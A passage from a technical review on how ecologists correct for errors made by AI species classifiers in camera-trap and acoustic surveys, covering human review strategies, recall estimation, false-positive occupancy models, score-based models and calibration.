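Reviewing a random 25% of the images gave an error of 0.16 to 0.24 when only reviewed images counted as detections. In the surveys where SpeciesNet could recognise the animals, this was worse than no review, because random review discards most of the records. If people review a quarter of the events, a species that passed the camera once in a week has a 25% chance of entering the data for that week, and one that passed four times has a 68% chance. Confirming suggested records gave the results closest to those of full review.

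Tabak turned the best of these methods into a two-step procedure:

1. People review two capture events from each camera.
2. For each species, site and week without a confirmed record, they review the event with the model's most confident suggestion. After each round, the software retrains a model of the project's species on the confirmed labels and produces new suggestions.

The review stops when a round confirms fewer than one new record for every five events that people open. Here a record means one species at one site in one week, however many times the animal appeared. An invented survey with 40 cameras might go like this:

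| Stage | Events reviewed | New records confirmed | Records per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two events per camera | 80 | 50 | 0.63 |
| Round 1 | 300 | 240 | 0.80 |
| Round 2 | 70 | 45 | 0.64 |
| Round 3 | 40 | 6 | 0.15 |

The third round falls below 0.2, so the review ends after 490 events and 341 confirmed records.

The drop was just as clear in the real surveys. People confirmed 0.6 to 1.0 new records per event reviewed until they had confirmed 92–98% of all the records in the survey, and fewer than 0.2 per event after that. When the rate dropped, they had reviewed 15–27% of the images, or 1.1 to 1.8 events per record. The remaining error in occupancy was 0.04 or less, including for lynx. Tabak suggests planning to review about 1.5 events for each record that the first step shows.

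This procedure recovers missed animals that a blank filter cannot, because the suggestions improve as the review goes on. SpeciesNet may mislabel a lynx, but a reviewer who opens the event will correct the label, and the retrained model can then suggest other events that may contain lynx. Wrong suggestions do little harm, because each one only makes the reviewer check an extra event and never enters the data.

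The stopping rule measures how productive the suggestions are, not how many records are still missing. If the model never suggests a species and the first step doesn't include it, the rounds will stop yielding records while that species is still missing from the data. Tabak knew that 92–98% of the records had been found because the surveys were already fully labelled. A new project would have to check some of the unreviewed images to find out. An average error of 0.04 can also be large for a rare species, since an occupancy of 0.05 could be estimated as 0.01 or 0.09.

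Haucke and colleagues found a similar reduction in reviewing when they tested a method that uses an occupancy model to choose which camera-days to review. Having people look at only the highest-scoring image from each chosen day, rather than every image, cut the number of images 64-fold after 100 reviews. Early results barely changed, but the final agreement with a full review on how habitat affects occupancy was 2.2 percentage points lower. Showing people the whole sequence around the top image cut the number ninefold. This takes more time, but it lets the reviewer check other images when the top one is unclear.

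### Why the least certain images are a poor place to start

Reviewing the least certain images first did little better than random review in Tabak's test. The method comes from active learning, an established way to train a model with fewer labels. Training on an image that the model classifies with low confidence can improve it more than training on another clear picture of a fox. Bothmann et al. (2023) use active learning to adapt a classifier to new animals or habitats with much less training data.

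An image that is useful for training a classifier may be useless for estimating occupancy. Suppose that in one week a camera records 20 clear visits by foxes and one blurred image. The blurred image may show another fox, a moving branch or something that nobody can identify. Reviewing the clearest fox image takes a few seconds and confirms that foxes were present that week. If people spend their time on blurred images and only reviewed images count, the data may not include foxes at all.

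The ranking could change if a project also accepted the model's confident labels without review. The 20 clear fox images would then already be in the data, and the blurred image might add a new species. Difficult images would also matter more for species that the model rarely labels with high confidence.

### The hedgehog workflow and the cost of a miss

Hitchcock and colleagues proposed a three-step workflow after finding that their classifier missed most hedgehogs. MegaDetector first removes empty images, using a low threshold so that it loses few animals. Conservation AI then names the species, using a high threshold so that few names are wrong. Finally, a person reviews four groups of images:

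1. those where MegaDetector found an animal but with a score below the threshold
2. those it labelled blank with a score below the threshold
3. those where Conservation AI named a species with a score below the threshold
4. all those that Conservation AI labelled blank

The fourth group matters most for hedgehogs, because the classifier usually detected nothing when it missed one. As long as MegaDetector keeps those images, a person will now see them. The second group is harder to define, since MegaDetector gives no score for "blank". It could include only images with a box just below the threshold. If it included every image without a confident box, people would have to review nearly all the blanks, and the filter would save almost no time.

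Hitchcock and colleagues did not test the workflow, so its recall and the reviewing time it would need are unknown. They timed the manual work at 3.2 seconds per image. At that speed, one person would need 756 hours, or about 95 eight-hour days, to review the project's 850,870 images. If the workflow sent a fifth of them to a person, the review would take 19 days. The timed images all showed hedgehogs, foxes or badgers, so a mixture of blanks and small, half-hidden animals could take more or less time.

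Misses can also make the reviewer's job slower. Alsini cites a finding that a missed animal costs a person four times what a correct label saves. If the model's recall is r, its net saving per animal, counted in units of one correct label, is

r − 4 × (1 − r)

This is positive only when recall is above 0.8. At a recall of 0.9, the saving is half a unit per animal. At the badger example's recall of 0.62, there is a loss of 0.9 units, so a person would label the animals faster without the model's help. (Time saved on blanks is separate, and may still make the model worthwhile.)

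The calculation applies when a person looks at every animal image and corrects the labels. When a filter deletes images, the reviewer spends no time on the animals it misses, because nobody opens those images. Missing more animals therefore makes the filter look more efficient.

### Estimating recall from the rejected images

A project that has kept its rejected images can estimate its misses by checking a random sample of them. If there are N rejected images and k of the n sampled ones show the species, the estimated number of misses is

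N × k / n

Suppose a system rejects 100,000 images, and people review a random 1,000 of them and find badgers in 5. The estimated number of missed badger images is 100,000 × 5 / 1,000, or 500. If the project also has 1,500 correct badger labels, estimated recall is 1,500 / (1,500 + 500), or 0.75.

Because the estimate is based on only five badger images, the 95% confidence interval for the number of misses runs from about 160 to 1,160, so recall could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.90. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on how many badger images are in the sample, and much less on how many images people open. To get within about 20% of the true number of misses, the sample needs nearly 100 badger images. At five per thousand, people would have to open about 19,000 images, which would take 17 hours at 3.2 seconds each.

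A simple random sample may provide almost no information about recall for rare species. If people review 1,000 of 100,000 images that the classifier did not label as lynx and find no lynx, the 95% upper limit on the proportion of missed lynx images is approximately 3/n, or 0.3%. The classifier could therefore still have missed up to about 300 lynx images. If it labelled 50 lynx images correctly, its recall could be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.

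Sampling more heavily where misses are likely makes the estimate of missed animals more precise. Suppose that 5,000 of the 100,000 rejected images contain a weak detection below the threshold, and that these include 400 of the 500 missed badgers. The project could open 500 of these images and 500 of the other 95,000, estimate the misses in each group separately and add the two results. The standard error would be about 150 images, compared with about 220 for a simple random sample of 1,000. A simple random sample would need more than twice as many images to reach the same standard error.

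Other groups worth checking include images taken shortly before or after a confirmed record, and images for which the species is among the classifier's lower-ranked predictions. A project should still sample the images that appear empty, because checking only flagged images will find some animals but reveal nothing about those that no model flagged.

Sampling by camera is just as important when misses are concentrated at particular cameras. A random sample of 1,000 images removed in Ontario would include, on average, only one from Barrett, the camera with more than half of the misses. A reviewer who opened 100 of Barrett's 147 removed images would find animals in about 38. For an occupancy study, sampling whole capture events is also better than sampling single images, because ten missed images from one visit may mean only one lost record.

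All these estimates assume that the reviewer finds every animal in the sample, which is hard after looking through hundreds of empty images. Smith, Wycherley and colleagues (2024) found in *Man versus machine* that their classifier was more accurate than human reviewers. They list fatigue, boredom and hurried looks at dark images among the sources of human error. If the reviewer overlooks one badger in five, the estimate of 500 misses should be 625. A project can measure this error rate by mixing known badger images into the sample and counting how many the reviewer finds.

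The classifier can also help find human mistakes. Haucke and colleagues checked images that scored highly for a species but were not labeled with that species by experts, and found obvious errors in the expert labels for two species.

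## Statistical models that allow for classifier errors

A project can leave classifier errors in the data and estimate how often they occur, instead of finding and correcting each one. Models that do this use the pattern of labels across sites and occasions, usually with a small set of records that people have checked. Ecologists developed most of these models to estimate occupancy, and many of the tests use sound recordings, which raise the same statistical problem as camera-trap images.

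### False-positive occupancy models

The standard occupancy model assumes that nobody records a species where it is absent. Royle and Link (2006), in *Generalized site occupancy models allowing for false positive and false negative errors*, dropped that assumption. Their model has one probability of a record per occasion at occupied sites, p<sub>11</sub>, and another at empty sites, p<sub>10</sub>. In a camera survey, p<sub>11</sub> combines the camera's detection probability, the classifier's recall and any false labels at occupied sites. With occupancy ψ, the probability of records on y particular occasions out of T is

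ψ × p<sub>11</sub><sup>y</sup> (1 − p<sub>11</sub>)<sup>T−y</sup> + (1 − ψ) × p<sub>10</sub><sup>y</sup> (1 − p<sub>10</sub>)<sup>T−y</sup>

If p<sub>10</sub> is zero, this is the standard model.

The formula doesn't show which group of sites is occupied, because swapping p<sub>11</sub> with p<sub>10</sub> and ψ with 1 − ψ gives exactly the same value. In Royle and Link's example, the species occupies 80% of sites, with a 70% chance of a record at occupied sites and 40% at empty ones. However many sites were surveyed, the data would fit equally well if the species occupied 20% of them, with a 40% chance of a record at occupied sites and 70% at empty ones.

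Royle and Link suggested assuming that p<sub>11</sub> is larger than p<sub>10</sub>. This assumption is usually reasonable, but a classifier with low recall could violate it. Suppose a classifier misses most lynx but often labels bobcats as lynx, and bobcats live mainly where lynx do not. Lynx labels could then be more common at sites without lynx than at sites with them.

Low recall also makes the estimates less precise, because it brings p<sub>11</sub> closer to p<sub>10</sub>. Royle and Link simulated surveys of 100 sites with five occasions, a true occupancy of 0.60 and a p<sub>10</sub> of 0.10:

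| p<sub>11</sub> | Standard model, average estimate | False-positive model, average estimate | False-positive model, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

The false-positive model removes most of the bias in every row, but in the last row a single survey could easily give an estimate of 0.35 or 0.77.

A more serious problem for classifiers is that the basic model assumes the same p<sub>11</sub> at every occupied site. In the earlier example, where recall was 0.9 at half the sites and 0.1 at the rest, misses lowered the standard model's estimate from 0.60 to 0.39. The false-positive model would lower it further, to about 0.31, because it would treat the scattered records from low-recall sites as errors at empty sites.

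Occupancy estimates from Royle and Link's bird data depend heavily on this assumption. For common yellowthroats, the standard model estimated occupancy at 0.72 and the false-positive model at 0.36. The false-positive model fitted much better, but it implies that about half of the roadside stops with yellowthroat records had no yellowthroats. Royle and Nichols, who had used some of the same data, instead attributed uneven records to differences in the number of birds, an approach that raises occupancy estimates. Without checked records, it is hard to know which explanation is right.

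Clement, Royle and Mixan (2022), in *Estimating occupancy from autonomous recording unit data in the presence of misclassifications*, encountered this problem in sound recordings. Competing models gave an implausible occupancy estimate of 0.00 at sites with numerous detections. Their own model allows detection to vary between sites, covers two species at once, and needs no manual checking.

### What verified records add

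A few verified records can show which group of sites is occupied. Suppose people confirm the species at ten sites in Royle and Link's example, and the classifier labelled it there on 70 of 100 occasions. We would expect about 70 labels at these sites if occupancy were 80%, but only about 40 if it were 20%, so the records support the 80% estimate.

Chambert, Miller and Nichols (2015), in *Modeling false positive detections in species occurrence data under different study designs*, built a general framework for combining uncertain records with verified ones. *Modeling of the multiple detection methods design*, an appendix to the paper, adds a second survey method that never gives false positives. If this method records the species at a site, the site must be occupied, so the "empty" half of the formula becomes zero and the site's other records provide information about p<sub>11</sub>.

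The software can still settle on the wrong answer. *Simulation study*, another appendix, describes a test with a true occupancy of 0.80. A model that used verified records only as proof that a site was occupied estimated occupancy at 0.77 from one set of starting values and 0.59 from another. The second run also estimated p<sub>10</sub> at 0.83, when the true value was 0.10. A model that estimated the rates of true and false detections from the checked records gave an occupancy of 0.78 both times. The wrong answer fitted the data less well, so running the software from several sets of starting values and keeping the best fit would have avoided it.

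*Designing occupancy studies when false-positive detections occur* (2016) found that adding a second method was inefficient when the model's assumptions held, but potentially useful when detection differed between sites or when researchers had guessed the error rates badly before the survey.

### Using a classifier's known recall

Some projects have no verified records of their own, but the classifier's developers have published its recall. Monchy and colleagues put this information into the model as a prior, a statement of which values are plausible before the analysis. Their model separates the camera from the classifier. With p for the chance that the camera records the species on a visit, ρ for the classifier's recall and f for its false-alarm rate, the chance of a label is

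p × ρ + (1 − p) × f at occupied sites, and f at empty sites

A simulation based on a study of lynx in France generated 1,000 surveys of 30 sites, with an occupancy of 0.8, a detection probability of 0.5, a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3. With 36 visits, the standard model estimated occupancy at 1 on average, because an empty site was almost certain to get at least one false label. The occupancy estimates from the new model, which allows for classifier errors, had a standard deviation of 0.22 with 12 visits and 0.08 with 36.

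More visits did not separate the camera's misses from the classifier's. Even with 36, the estimate of p was 0.17 too high on average and the estimate of recall 0.15 too low. For one simulated dataset, these combinations fitted equally well:

| Camera detection, p | Classifier recall, ρ | Estimated occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

All three give the same chance of a label at an occupied site, about 0.63, and the same estimate of occupancy.

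The team then compared four priors for recall on 100 simulated datasets. Estimates of p were 0.13 too high on average with a prior that treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, but only 0.02 too low with a narrow prior around the true recall of 0.9. The occupancy estimates changed little. The paper gives two descriptions of the narrow prior, one carrying about as much information as 50 checked images of the species and the other about as much as 85.

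These simulations used a prior centred on the correct value. A reviewer for the peer-review service PCI Ecology asked how much an unsuitable prior would bias the results. This matters when a classifier is used at a new site, where its recall may differ. In the French study by Gimenez and colleagues, recall for chamois was 0.81 in one area and 0.08 in another. A prior based on the first area would have caused the model to attribute the classifier's misses in the second area to the cameras.

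### Scores instead of labels

A threshold of 0.77 treats scores of 0.76 and 0.10 as the same, although an image that scores 0.76 is far more likely to show the species. Rhinehart, Turek and Kitzes (2022) developed a continuous-score occupancy model that uses the scores themselves. It assumes that scores follow one bell curve for recordings with the species and another for those without it. If θ is the share of recordings at an occupied site that contain the species, the probability density of a score x is

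θ × Normal(x; μ<sub>1</sub>, σ<sub>1</sub>) + (1 − θ) × Normal(x; μ<sub>0</sub>, σ<sub>0</sub>) at occupied sites

Normal(x; μ<sub>0</sub>, σ<sub>0</sub>) at empty sites

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each curve. The model estimates the curves and occupancy together, and people can add verified recordings to help it tell the curves apart.

Katsis, Rhinehart and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of statistical methods for deriving occupancy estimates*, tested it on recordings of howler monkeys in Belize. On a logit scale, which stretches out scores near 0 and 1, recordings with monkeys had a mean score of 2.6 (standard deviation 2.3), and those without had a mean of −2.2 (standard deviation 1.1). With these curves, a raw score of 0.73 is about 26 times as likely in a recording with monkeys as in one without, but a threshold of 0.77 would discard it.

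The team ran several models on data from 58 sites. They had confirmed monkeys at 32 of them, or 55%, after checking thousands of four-second recordings:

| Model | Recordings checked at each site | Estimated occupancy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 highest-scoring, from separate days | 0.57 |
| Standard | 10 at random | 0.26 |
| Royle and Link's | None | 0.56 |
| Continuous-score | None | 0.72 |
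| Continuous-score | 10 highest-scoring | 0.53 |
| Continuous-score | 10 at random | 0.61 |

The continuous-score model did well only with verified recordings, and even then it was no better than the standard model with ten well-chosen checks per site. Rhinehart, who helped develop the continuous-score model, was a co-author of this comparison. However, the test used a good classifier and a loud species, howler monkeys. Katsis and colleagues suggest that false-positive models may be more useful for poor classifiers or elusive species, where people would have to check many more recordings to find one with the animal.

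The other models were sensitive to choices that a project can't be sure of getting right in advance. Royle and Link's model gave estimates within 0.14 of the confirmed figure at thresholds above 0.25, but up to 0.45 away at lower ones. *Improving occupancy estimation when two types of observational error occur* (Miller et al., 2011) had proposed a model that separates certain from uncertain detections. At a threshold of 0.01, the model's occupancy estimate was 0.97 when people checked the highest-scoring recordings and 0.16 when they checked random ones.

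### Choosing which records to verify

ACORN, a review method that Haucke and colleagues published in September 2026, extends the continuous-score model. For each unchecked record, it calculates how much a reviewer's "yes" or "no" is expected to reduce uncertainty about occupancy, detection and the effects of habitat. Reviewers check the most useful batch, the software updates the model, and the process repeats.

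The team also changed how the model uses scores. The original assumes that images without the species score the same at occupied and empty sites, but for most species these images scored higher at occupied sites. One reason is errors in the expert labels, and the classifier may also give higher scores to backgrounds where the species is common. Such differences can distort both the score curves and the occupancy estimates when one model estimates them together. ACORN therefore estimates the curves first, from the scores and checked labels, and the occupancy model cannot change them.

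Haucke and colleagues tested ACORN with SpeciesNet on 25 camera-trap species and with a sound classifier on 50 bird species. They compared its estimates with those from a standard occupancy model fitted to complete expert labels, on four measures: occupancy at each site, the ranking of sites, the effects of conditions on occupancy, and their effects on detection. Before anyone had checked a record, average agreement for the camera traps was 0.89 with the classifier's scores and 0.42 without them. For the birds, it was 0.74 with the scores and 0.44 without them.

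The next table shows the median number of records that people had to check before the average difference in site occupancy fell to the level shown. All three methods used the scores. A record is either one day at one camera or one sound recording, which is usually ten minutes long.

| Data | Target difference | Random choice | Highest scores first | ACORN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | 0.05 | 375 | 125 | 50 |
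| Birds | 0.10 | 305 | 130 | 35 |

Checking the highest scores first works fairly well because it confirms detections quickly, but it wastes effort on repeated detections at sites where the species is already known to live. ACORN more often chose sites that nobody had checked.

The team estimated that ACORN would reduce camera-trap review from 125 hours to 3.5 hours per species, at a review speed of 500 images an hour. The saving is smaller for a survey of many species, because reviewers can label all of them in one full review. Ten species could need 35 hours if ACORN chose different days for each.

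The test also left out the rarest species, which often have the lowest recall. Each of the 25 camera-trap species appeared on at least 41 camera-days. In a separate simulation where scores changed with habitat, estimating the curves first gave better estimates of the habitat effect but slightly worse estimates of occupancy at individual sites.

### Calibration and discarded scores

Scores are easier to use once they are calibrated, meaning that labels with a score of 0.7 are correct 70% of the time. To calibrate a classifier, people check a sample of images across the range of scores and fit a curve that relates each score to the share of correct labels. Cohen, Schliep and colleagues (2026) note in *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* that calibration requires extra data, such as manual labels (citing Dussert and colleagues, 2025).

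The sum of a classifier's calibrated probabilities estimates how many images contain the species, including images that a threshold would exclude. If 100 images each have a 20% chance of showing a badger, about 20 of them do, but a threshold of 0.65 would count none.

Like precision, calibration may not hold at a site where the species is rarer. If badgers appear in 10% of images at one site and 1% at another, a score that corresponds to a 55% chance of a badger at the first site corresponds to only about a 10% chance at the second.

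Cowans and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improving the integration of artificial intelligence* that ecologists still lack a general workflow from images to estimates, partly because it is unclear how to use classifier scores, which classifier to choose, how much of the work to automate, and which statistical method to use. These decisions affect each other. For example, a project that saves only the labels above a threshold cannot later fit a continuous-score model.

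Discarding low scores can also bias a result if the scores are related to what the study is measuring. Cohen and colleagues make this argument in a study of body condition in white-tailed deer, which a model rated from 1 (very thin) to 5 (plump). In an invented example, a survey photographs 100 thin deer and 100 healthy ones, and a threshold keeps 50 of the thin deer and 80 of the healthy ones. The share of healthy deer rises from 50% to 62%. Discarding low-scoring species labels would cause a similar bias if scores were lower in woodland or at night.

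A combined model uses both the classifier's scores and manual ratings, and estimates the errors in each. It was compared, in 100 simulated datasets, with a threshold method that kept only ratings with at least 90% confidence and treated them as correct. The combined model, with a tenth of the images rated by hand, detected one weak environmental effect 98% of the time, compared with 69% for the threshold method. Its 95% intervals contained the true value 97% of the time, compared with 81% for the threshold method.

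This simulation is better evidence of lost information than of the bias in the invented example, because the simulated AI's confidence scores were, on average, the same for thin and healthy deer. In the real survey, a 90% threshold discarded 30% of the photo sequences. A simpler model fitted to the rest did not detect the link between good body condition and green, open habitat that the combined model detected. The simpler model also did not account for rating errors, so the threshold may not be the only reason it missed the link.

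### Correcting counts and activity patterns

For counts, the simplest correction is to rearrange the earlier formula:

estimated true events = labelled events × precision / recall

This has to be done separately for each habitat if recall differs between them. In an invented survey with no false positives, people check a sample of events from each habitat:

| Habitat | Labelled events | Recall in the checked sample | Estimated true events |
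|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 240 | 64 of 80 (0.80) | 300 |
| Woodland | 120 | 16 of 40 (0.40) | 300 |

Badgers seemed twice as common in meadows, but the difference came entirely from recall.

The corrected counts are less certain than they look, because recall is itself an estimate. If the woodland recall of 0.40 were exact, the 95% interval for the corrected count of 300 events would run from about 250 to 360. Because that recall was estimated from only 40 checked events, the interval runs from about 200 to 460. To include this uncertainty in the spread of later results, a project can repeat the analysis a thousand times, each time correcting the counts with a plausible recall drawn at random for each habitat.

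Activity patterns need the same correction by time of day. In the earlier example, the classifier detected 30 events at night with a recall of 0.5 and 36 by day with a recall of 0.9. Counting each night event as 2 and each day event as 1.11 restores the true numbers, 60 and 40. Few projects could check enough events to estimate recall for every hour, so broader periods such as day, night and twilight are more practical. If recall changes within a period, some of the distortion will remain.

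A joint model can estimate abundance and the correction for classifier errors. According to Cohen and colleagues, Spence and colleagues (2025) modelled two counts per site, one from manual labels and one from AI labels. The model can estimate how the two counts are related from sites that have both, then use that relationship where people have checked little of the data. The AI count comes from final labels, so the model does not use the information in the classifier's scores.

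### Errors that no model can correct

Statistical models can't correct the estimates for a species if the classifier has no label for it or never gives it a usable score. Dividing the count by recall doesn't help, because a count of zero stays zero. A false-positive model doesn't help either, because a site where the classifier misses every animal produces the same labels as an empty site. People have to find some of the animals in the images before the estimates can be corrected.

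Verified records can correct for uneven recall only if they include the places and times where recall is low. Suppose a classifier misses every badger at five of 100 cameras, where tall grass hides most of the animal. If people check 200 rejected images spread evenly over the cameras, only ten come from those five. If one in 20 rejected images there shows a badger, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten does. The project would then probably apply the recall estimated at the other 95 cameras to all 100, and the five would still appear to have no badgers.
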